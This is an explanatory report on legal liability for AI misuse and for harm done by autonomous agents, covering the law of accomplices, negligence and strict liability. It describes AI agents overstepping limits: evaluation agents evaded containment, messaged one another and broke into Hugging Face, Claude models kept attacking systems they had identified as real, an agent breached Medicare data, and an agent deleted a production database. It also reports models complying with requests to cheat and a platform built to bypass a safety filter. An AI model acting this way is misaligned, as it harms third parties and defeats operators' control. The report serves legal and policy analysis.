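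The same investigations turned up a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, who used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without human approval. It trained the target-recognition program on footage of fighting in Ukraine and tested parts of the system on real circuit boards. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, and eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

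A China-based app studio used Claude to defraud users of more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI characters talking to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio also hired real people to make video calls so that customers would trust the AI characters too. Its instructions to Claude resembled those of a legitimate role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

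A user can also have the system carry out much of a crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal chose extortion as the task, and the agent helped decide which data to take and worked out ransom demands based on the victims' finances. Some demands exceeded 500,000 dollars.

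OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published similar cases. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), the company banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, to romance scammers and to a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister. Some users exposed their own activities. OpenAI (2025) connected a group of malware developers to Russian-speaking criminals partly because the developers had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such criminals. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence campaign whose operators asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that discussed how they kept their activities secret.

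People can also alter the system around a model without changing the model. In May 2026 an Anthropic safety filter blocked a grant application for research that could make a dangerous virus spread more easily. The company traced the application to a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The platform's developer had built it to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and the same research could help to produce vaccines, but the developer was deliberately bypassing a safeguard.

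These reports are good evidence that such misuse happens, but poor evidence of how often. The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked notable cases rather than typical ones. Its reports also omit the people it never detected. The companies themselves judge who was behind each account, and outsiders can rarely check.

### Setting a goal without asking how

The best evidence on vague goals comes from 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). They used a standard test of honesty in which participants see a die roll and report the number, earning one US cent for each point they report. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

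In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the die rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reports to a simple program and were split into three groups that instructed it in different ways. One group wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a 2, report a 6". Another group chose one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from. In one set every report was accurate, in another some reports were inflated, and in the third every report was a 6. The last group turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

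A second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Among those who did, the results were nearly the same:

| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose training examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's wish to think of themselves as honest, which is harder after writing a rule for lying than after turning a dial toward profit. The researchers had not expected the drop from 95 to 75 per cent, and their explanation doesn't account for it, because people who wrote rules had to spell out the lie. People may find it easier to write one dishonest rule than to tell ten lies.

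The 15 per cent figure also needs care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. Some participants may also have preferred the middle of a scale. The main pattern held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, and the dial results held when they changed the labels. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

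In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, instead of setting a dial, for a human agent and for an AI model. The participants said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, though independent readers put it at 40 per cent. People did not ask machines to cheat noticeably more than they asked humans. But the models usually obeyed, while many of the 975 people hired as agents refused to cheat, even though they earned more by following instructions. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent.

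The researchers then tried a task closer to everyday life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid a 35 per cent tax on the declared amount, which went to the Red Cross. This time people asked machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent. The models complied with about 60 per cent of requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating.

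Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong, a statement that misreporting the die roll was dishonest, and an outright prohibition on misreporting. They put each warning either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The prohibition at the end of the request worked best in both tasks. In the die task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating after any of the warnings, while the other three models mostly kept cheating unless the prohibition came at the end of the request. In the tax task, most models also responded well to milder warnings at the end of the request. Relying on specific prohibitions is difficult for a supplier, which can easily add one general warning to every conversation but can't write a prohibition for every possible fraud.

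All four models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The findings about the dial and the training examples should last longer because they don't depend on any language model, but they come from American participants who stood to gain 25 cents.

### Proving what someone intended

Fraud generally requires proof that the accused meant to deceive. A written rule telling a system to report die rolls of two as sixes is close to an admission of that intent. Intent is harder to prove when someone only sets the system to pursue profit, because that setting contains no instruction to lie.

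The doctrine of wilful blindness in American criminal law offers a partial answer. As the Supreme Court stated it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a person counts as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Someone who chose the training examples in which every report was a six would have trouble claiming not to know how the program would behave. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group to predict the behavior of a program trained on each set, the most common answers were correct.

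A profit goal is weaker evidence of intent outside the laboratory. The die game offers no honest way to earn more, so anyone who asks for more profit is asking for false reports. A shop manager who tells pricing software to raise revenue leaves it plenty of honest options, so a prosecutor would have to look at what happened afterwards. It would be much better evidence if the manager saw the software inventing discounts and left it running.

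Delegating to a machine also removes a person who might have objected. A clerk who receives a dishonest order can refuse it or later testify about it, though Köbis and colleagues note that a machine may leave more evidence than a human agent would. They recommend always letting people do the task themselves, which about three quarters of participants in the language-model studies said they would prefer in future. They also recommend avoiding controls that make it easy to claim ignorance. An employer could, for example, make managers state what the software must not do before they set it a target.

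### When a supplier shares the guilt

Criminals used products made by Anthropic, OpenAI and DJI, but this alone doesn't make those companies accomplices. American courts distinguish between a company that supplies something a criminal can use, one that knows some customers misuse its product, and one that actively helps them do so.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) began when the family of one of the 39 people killed by an ISIS gunman at an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google. The family said ISIS used the platforms to recruit and raise money, and the companies' algorithms recommended its posts. They said the companies knew this and removed too little ISIS content.

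The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They accepted that the companies knew they were playing some part in ISIS's activities, but found that ISIS members had received the same service as everyone else. The algorithms matched any kind of post with whoever was likely to look at it. To be liable for aiding an attack, a company had to take part in it consciously and culpably. Courts weigh knowledge and help together, so weak evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other. The family had mainly shown that the companies failed to act, and had identified no legal duty to cut ISIS off.

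Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) took the same approach in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*. Mexico had sued seven American gunmakers and a distributor over weapons that reached its drug cartels. A federal statute bars most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of guns, so Mexico had to argue that the makers had aided illegal sales by dealers. It alleged that they knowingly supplied corrupt dealers, imposed too few controls on sales and designed guns to appeal to cartels, such as a pistol with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

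The justices again ruled unanimously for the companies. They noted that the makers sold to independent distributors rather than to dealers, and that Mexico had not identified the dealers it accused. They added that the pistols might also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. The Court accepted that responsible makers might well control their distributors more tightly, but called the failure to do so indifference rather than help. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* emphasises that makers can still be liable in some cases.

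Both decisions contrast these companies with a mail-order pharmacy in a 1943 case, *Direct Sales v. United States*. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets every month, at least 300 times as much morphine as the average doctor needed. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, even after the authorities had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were getting drugs from it.

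| What the supplier does | Example | Accomplice? |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a product that criminals can use | Mobile phones | No |
| Knows that some customers misuse it and treats everyone alike | Twitter, the gunmakers | Usually not |
| Knows of a customer's crime and encourages it | The pharmacy | Yes |

A supplier that knows which customer is breaking the law but sells to it on ordinary terms falls between the last two rows. In the Mexican case, the Court thought it "far from clear" that such sales could ever be enough for liability. In the Twitter case, it left open whether selling especially dangerous goods to a terrorist group might be enough.

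Liability under copyright law has also narrowed. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled for Cox, an internet provider that had not cut off customers who pirated music. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to infringement. Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reports that two justices agreed with the result but thought the majority had limited liability "needlessly".

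These rulings protect an AI company that discovers a rocket programme among its customers and ends the programme's access. The protection would be less certain if the company identified the programme and kept serving it. The company could argue that it treated all customers alike, but a model that writes new guidance software at the rocket engineers' request gives them more help than Twitter gave ISIS by hosting its posts.

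It is also unclear when an AI company knows something. In a few of the dating-app conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm to the customer in its written reasoning but stayed in character. Nobody at the company knows about the harm until an employee reads that reasoning.

### How much suppliers should have to prevent

The main argument for wider duties is that a supplier can often prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. An AI company can see that one studio is running thousands of characters on a dating app, while a person deceived by the app sees only one conversation. Rytr could similarly tell from its usage records who its heaviest users were.

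Prevention isn't always easy or lasting, however. The developer of the virologists' platform regained access to Claude within days of the ban. The Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may combine several models, so if one company refuses them, they may just turn to another. This is a reason to put the same duty on all suppliers, though no country can easily enforce it against foreign companies or for models that people run on their own computers.

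The argument against wider duties is that suppliers would withhold useful tools. If Anthropic were liable as an accomplice for every weapon it failed to notice, it would have good reason to refuse most questions about viruses, drones and navigation. When the company examined 30 days of use by institutions tied to hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. An internet provider with a similar duty might cut off a whole household because one member had pirated music. Suppliers would also have to read more of their customers' private work.

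This is a strong argument against treating careless suppliers as accomplices, but a weaker one against giving them any duty at all. In the Twitter case, the Supreme Court noted that legislatures have passed statutes when they wanted companies to remove content. A legislature could require AI suppliers to investigate strong warning signs and stop serving customers they find are planning serious harm. A supplier that ignored this duty would be penalized, but much less severely than if it were guilty of the customer's crime. The duty suits a company that serves the customer every day, but would do much less about a drone that a shop sold two years ago.

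## When a system exceeds what its operator asked

The dating-app studio and the rocket engineers in Yemen knew what they wanted from Claude. But in the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other people's computers or destroyed their own operator's data when nobody had told them to. In the break-ins, the company that made the agent was also running it, so it could not blame a careless or criminal customer.

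### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, an agent must exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI (2026) had switched off the filters that normally block risky cyber activity to measure the most its models could do. The agents could install software packages through an internal service but had no direct internet access. In most tests, OpenAI meant them to work separately.

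The agents got past both restrictions. They exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

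Much of the attack was unnecessary. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that most of the agents already had the right flag but had read online that the test also checked how an agent found it, which OpenAI's version didn't do. In July the company had described the agents as fixed on a narrow testing goal, but in August it reported that some had drifted from their own tasks and were collecting access that might help the group. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and weighed that against the goal of finding a solution.

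Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement, but did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July. The company linked the incident to the Hugging Face attack the next day and publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

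Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude's task was to break into an invented target and find a flag. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look.

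Three Claude models behaved differently. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the invented company's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Each time, the model eventually identified the company as real in its reasoning but continued the attack. Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems ran. It had considered in its reasoning that the internet might be real, then returned to the view that everything was simulated. A newer research model stopped once it identified the target as real in its reasoning. That is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

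Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs, and began notifying the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, only to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese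 reveals* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard a week after that. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. The government was slow to read the email, but OpenAI had known about the breach for four weeks before sending it and chose the address.

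### What an agent is told and what it can reach

People limit an agent through its instructions, which are text it is supposed to follow, and its access, which is what it is able to do on the computers around it. An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, shows why the difference matters.

On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the company's system used for testing. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the deletion took nine seconds. He spent Saturday helping rental firms whose customers had arrived to collect cars that the firms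 no longer had on record.

Several people and companies had supplied the instructions and the access:

| What the agent had | Kind | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| A routine job in the staging environment | Instruction | PocketOS |
| Rules against destructive commands | Instruction | Cursor and PocketOS |
| A digital key, stored in an unrelated file it could read | Access | Crane, who had created it to manage web addresses |
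| That key's power over the whole account | Access | Railway, through its system for issuing keys |
| Immediate deletion with no confirmation | Access | Railway |

Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, and it listed the rules it had broken. He calls the list a confession, but it is weaker evidence than one, because a language model asked to explain a mistake can write a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what happened. One of the rules the agent quoted referred specifically to git commands, which manage versions of source code. The wording therefore didn't cover databases, though a person would see that the rule's purpose did.

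Crane says Railway's keys could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies on Railway's behalf that narrower keys existed, but admits that customers could easily miss them and that the easiest way to create a key gave it too much power. The narrower keys he describes are limited in where they work, but not in what they can do there. One issued for the live project could presumably still have deleted the live data, so Crane's complaint is still partly valid.

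Railway recovered the database. It also added a 48-hour delay to deletions made by software, the same delay it already applied when people deleted something on its website.

An instruction to an agent protects nobody if the agent ignores it, so most of the responsibility belongs to those who supplied the access. Railway let a key meant for web addresses delete a business's data at once. Crane didn't know the key could do this, which is a fair excuse for storing it but a poor one for having no recent backup outside Railway. According to Crane, Cursor had advertised guardrails against this kind of damage, so it can't claim that its written rules were only advice.

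At Anthropic, the prompt ruled out internet access, but the machines allowed it. Either a correct prompt or a closed connection might have prevented the break-ins. OpenAI restricted access in its test, but the restrictions failed. Limits on access are better than instructions only if they are strong enough to contain the agent.

### Whose intent could count

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing on 30 September that the reports on Hugging Face would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Johnson (2026) quotes this comparison in *The legal questions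 raised by agentic AI hacks* and explains that the replacement matters so much because no human at these companies directed the attacks.

If a human hacker had written "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, a prosecutor would show the note to the jury as evidence of intent. But an agent cannot be a defendant, and the law does not recognise its reasoning as intent. The engineers who started the test intended an attack on the test software. Nothing suggests that they wanted their agents to get into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent.

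A company can commit a crime through its staff, but Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* points out that its guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". This makes a prosecutor's job harder when different employees know different things. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after agent activity crashed an internal service. The leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board or how important it was. They closed the gaps they knew of, and the tests resumed. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees of a bank knew, but combined knowledge does not easily amount to an intention that none of the employees had.

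This leaves recklessness, but Ryan Calo, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, thinks a criminal case would probably fail. In Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he says a company would have to be "at least reckless", which he describes as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. American criminal codes usually classify near-certainty as knowledge, and define recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A manager who had heard about the events of May and restarted the tests without asking more questions might meet the codes' lower standard for recklessness but not Calo's.

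Even that might not be enough under the present Act. Its recklessness provision covers damage that follows an intentional break-in, so the access itself must still be intentional. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

In Australia, OpenAI had not asked for an attack, which makes intent even harder to find. At PocketOS there may have been no unauthorised access, because the agent used a valid key that Railway's system accepted.

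### How repetition changes what is foreseeable

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company to have such an incident can say it didn't know it could happen. After the second, third or fourth, he thinks, a company at least knows that it can happen again. Calo also expects that it will be easier to prove that someone could have anticipated an incident. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, notes that by August Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had disclosed serious containment failures of their own. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler writes more cautiously in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, but do show that the risk is "no longer hypothetical".

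The order in which companies learned of the incidents matters more than the order in which the incidents happened. Anthropic's earliest cases date from April, but it discovered them in July. What OpenAI's own staff saw in late May could have warned it about the Medicare breach, but the Hugging Face disclosure couldn't have, because it came a month after the breach.

Kajunju's argument also moves too quickly from foreseeing a kind of event to knowing that one will occur. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, so an engineer starting a single run could honestly expect nothing to go wrong. But if each run carried that risk independently, a company that did 100,000 of them would have about a 99 per cent chance of at least one break-in. The real figure is uncertain, because four of the six runs shared a scenario and Anthropic has changed its procedures, but the company still has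 more reason than the engineer to expect a break-in.

Matthias thought a statistical forecast of this kind could not settle responsibility for a particular error. Such a forecast is often enough to prove negligence, but usually not intent. A firm that builds skyscrapers can be nearly sure that some worker will eventually get hurt, but courts don't conclude that it meant to hurt anyone. Repeated incidents therefore make negligence much easier to prove, and recklessness somewhat easier if managers ignored specific warnings, but they do little to show that hacking was intentional.

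### What lawmakers, regulators and litigants have done

A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, had already removed one defence to civil claims. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly at fault. The law would help Hugging Face only a little in a claim against OpenAI, because Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI had done something wrong, and it doesn't change the intent required for a crime.

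Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, and the agency has opened an investigation. This is consistent with his dissent in the Rytr case. He objected there to blaming a toolmaker for what its customers might choose to do, but no customer makes that choice when OpenAI runs its own agent. The FTC's power over unfair practices also avoids much of the intent problem, because a practice can be unfair without anyone intending harm.

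On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law. According to Liu, it wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and it isn't asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", though it accepts that the breach was serious. An injunction would be useful mainly if there were another break-in, which could then put the company in violation of a court order. But LASST may have to explain why it is entitled to sue, since the victim was Hugging Face.

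Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. The bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) describes a separate test for each group in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

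The developer's test would largely solve the intent problem. Leading AI companies measure their models' hacking ability, so they could hardly deny knowing about it, and most cases would depend on whether their precautions were reasonable. That seems a fair question in a claim for compensation, but it is a low standard for a crime, especially one that Murphy has said could send executives to prison. A company might be convicted for carelessness about a weakness that nobody had yet discovered.

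The bill remains a proposal. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party, which worries about falling behind China. The day before the hearing, President Trump announced that AI executives had signed a safety commitment, which he called "morally binding". Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

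The European Commission may act sooner. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the companies' tests, but it would be odd if an exemption meant for laboratory work protected an agent that had left the laboratory.

### Existing law, strict liability or an employer's liability

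Ohm thinks existing law can do a good deal. Victims could sue for negligence or product liability, and he praises the common law for adapting old principles to new situations. But he expects "a lot of confusing case law" and would prefer a clear statute. A negligence claim fits Anthropic's case fairly well because the company itself has listed precautions that could have prevented the break-ins, such as checking the internet connections before the tests. Such a claim would be harder to make against a company that had isolated its agents carefully and still failed. An outsider would have to reconstruct what happened from records that only the company holds.

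Under strict liability, the victim wouldn't have to prove fault. Ohm wants Congress to consider imposing it when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. LawAI makes a similar proposal for attacks on infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, partly because the people who carry out such attacks often can't afford to compensate their victims.

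The case for strict liability is strong for the gravest harms. A company that releases thousands of agents trained to break into computers has chosen an unusually dangerous activity, and it can insure against the risk or slow down. Strict liability fits smaller losses less well. If developers were strictly liable for everything, Anthropic would have had to pay for PocketOS's lost data, although it had neither created the key nor designed Railway's deletion system. A company that must pay for every incident it uncovers also has a reason to look less hard, unless the law requires it to keep records and report what they show. Anthropic found its break-ins by looking, and its victims might never have found them.

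A third approach extends an employer's vicarious liability to AI agents. The operator, who chose the task and benefits from the work, bears the cost. The obstacle is that the machine has committed no legal wrong for its operator to answer for, which would also protect the grocery company whose robot hit the kneeling man. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes giving agents legal duties of their own, which would remove this obstacle. The alternative is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable.

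That alternative is simpler, but comparing the agent to a human employee is less exact than it sounds. Anthropic concedes that a human taking the steps Mythos 5 took to publish its software would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise. A human who had also been told that the internet was disconnected might have taken longer to realise it. A court would have to decide how far to assume that the hypothetical employee shared the agent's false belief, which the employer had supplied.

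The ordinary rule also generally exempts employers when an employee abandons the job to pursue some purpose of their own. Applying that exception here would be dangerous, because an operator would be better protected the further its agents strayed from their instructions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to finish their assigned test, so they were arguably still doing their job. The agents that gave up on their tasks and gathered access for the group look more like employees who had abandoned the job.

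A legislature could adopt the employer's rule without that exception, and for damage to outsiders this looks like the best starting point. Hugging Face and the Australian government would have a claim against whoever set the agent to work, and would not need to prove what anyone intended. The rule would not give Crane a claim, because PocketOS was the operator. The rental firms that lost their bookings could claim from PocketOS, which would then have to recover what it could from Cursor, Railway or Anthropic.

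## Dividing the cost of harm between operator and maker

Courts have little experience with AI agents that break into computers, but they have long dealt with people hurt by machines. The man whose wrist the delivery robot broke could claim that someone was careless, that the robot was a defective product, or that an employer must pay for an employee's wrongdoing. He can make all three claims at once, but each requires different proof.

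### What an injured person must prove

The duty of care is easy to establish in a negligence claim, because the grocery company sends machines down a public pavement and the duty plainly covers a broken wrist. To prove a breach, he has to identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken and this one didn't, such as giving each supervisor fewer robots. He must also show that the precaution would probably have prevented the collision. In California, AB 316 stops the company from arguing that the robot acted on its own. Even so, he may struggle to prove carelessness, because the company holds most of the evidence about how it ran its robots.

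In a product liability claim against the robotics firm, he doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The rules vary from place to place. In Florida, a claimant must prove that the product was defective or unreasonably dangerous, that the defect existed when the product left the maker, and that it caused the injury, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

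Florida courts use two tests for a faulty design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product isn't reasonably safe without it. A lock on the robot's sensitivity setting might be such a design. The risk-utility test brings back much of the argument about carelessness, because the two sides dispute what the maker should have done.

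A poor warning can make a well-designed product defective. The injured man never saw the robot's manual, but Florida courts let bystanders claim that a maker failed to warn the product's user. He would have to show that the warning was inadequate and that this caused the accident. If nobody at the grocery company read the manual, he would normally lose, because better wording would not have prevented the accident.

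To make the grocery company pay as an employer, the claimant must prove that an employee committed a wrong in the course of the job. The technician's careless adjustment would probably meet this test, but an employee racing a borrowed robot on the weekend would not.

### Misuse and alteration as defences

The robotics firm will probably argue that the grocery company misused or altered the robot. Alteration is a defence because the defect must have existed before the sale. If the technician broke through a lock to change the setting, the firm can argue that the robot was safe when sold. Misuse is a defence because makers don't have to design against everything a buyer might do, such as using a parked robot to anchor a freezer.

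Both defences become weaker if the maker could have foreseen the problem, because the tests for a defect cover foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. Another person's predictable carelessness doesn't usually excuse the maker either. The misuse may then reduce what the maker pays, but it seldom ends the claim.

### What a precaution is worth

Courts still have to decide how much care is enough. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the question into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while nobody was on board. A precaution is due when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

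B < P × L

Suppose, with invented figures, that a carmaker can fit a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road, at a cost of 100 dollars per car. Without it, each car has a 1-in-50,000 chance of a crash through inattention that would cost 10 million dollars. The expected loss is 10,000,000 ÷ 50,000, or 200 dollars per car. If the camera would prevent every such crash, it would save 200 dollars per car, which is more than it costs, and the maker should fit it. If it would prevent only 40 per cent of them, it would save 80 dollars and wouldn't be worth its cost.

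The burden therefore has to be compared with the harm that the precaution would prevent. A software restriction that costs 5 dollars per car and prevents a tenth of the crashes would save 20 dollars, so the formula would require it even if it didn't require the camera. Makers can easily overestimate the savings from a monitor if drivers learn to satisfy it without watching the road. The formula also requires someone to put a price on a death, which juries already do when they award damages.

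Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compares the two rules. Under negligence, a company takes every precaution worth taking because it then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability, it takes the same precautions because it pays for every accident it causes. The rules differ in how much they encourage a risky activity.

Suppose a robot delivery earns the grocery company 60 cents but causes an average of $1 of harm, even after the company has taken every worthwhile precaution. Under negligence, the company keeps its 60 cents and makes the delivery, although the harm exceeds the profit. Under strict liability, it would lose 40 cents, so it would raise its price or send a human courier.

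Strict liability has the opposite weakness, because when the maker pays for all harm, potential victims have less reason to limit their exposure to the risk. This matters little for pedestrians, who cannot easily avoid robots, but more for a driver who decides how often and where to use an automated car. The economic case for strict liability is therefore stronger when the victim is a bystander than when the victim is the operator.

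### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was steering and would have limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

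McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking. He later accepted that driving safely was his job, but he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes. He settled with Angulo and with Benavides Leon's family, who also sued Tesla.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists these arguments to attack them. The manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee switch it on on a county road. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, yet the car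 neither braked nor sounded an alert.

Tesla also had records of how McGee drove. In three months, the car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Despite these records, Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of the system. One of the plaintiffs' experts proposed suspending a driver for a week after three lockouts.

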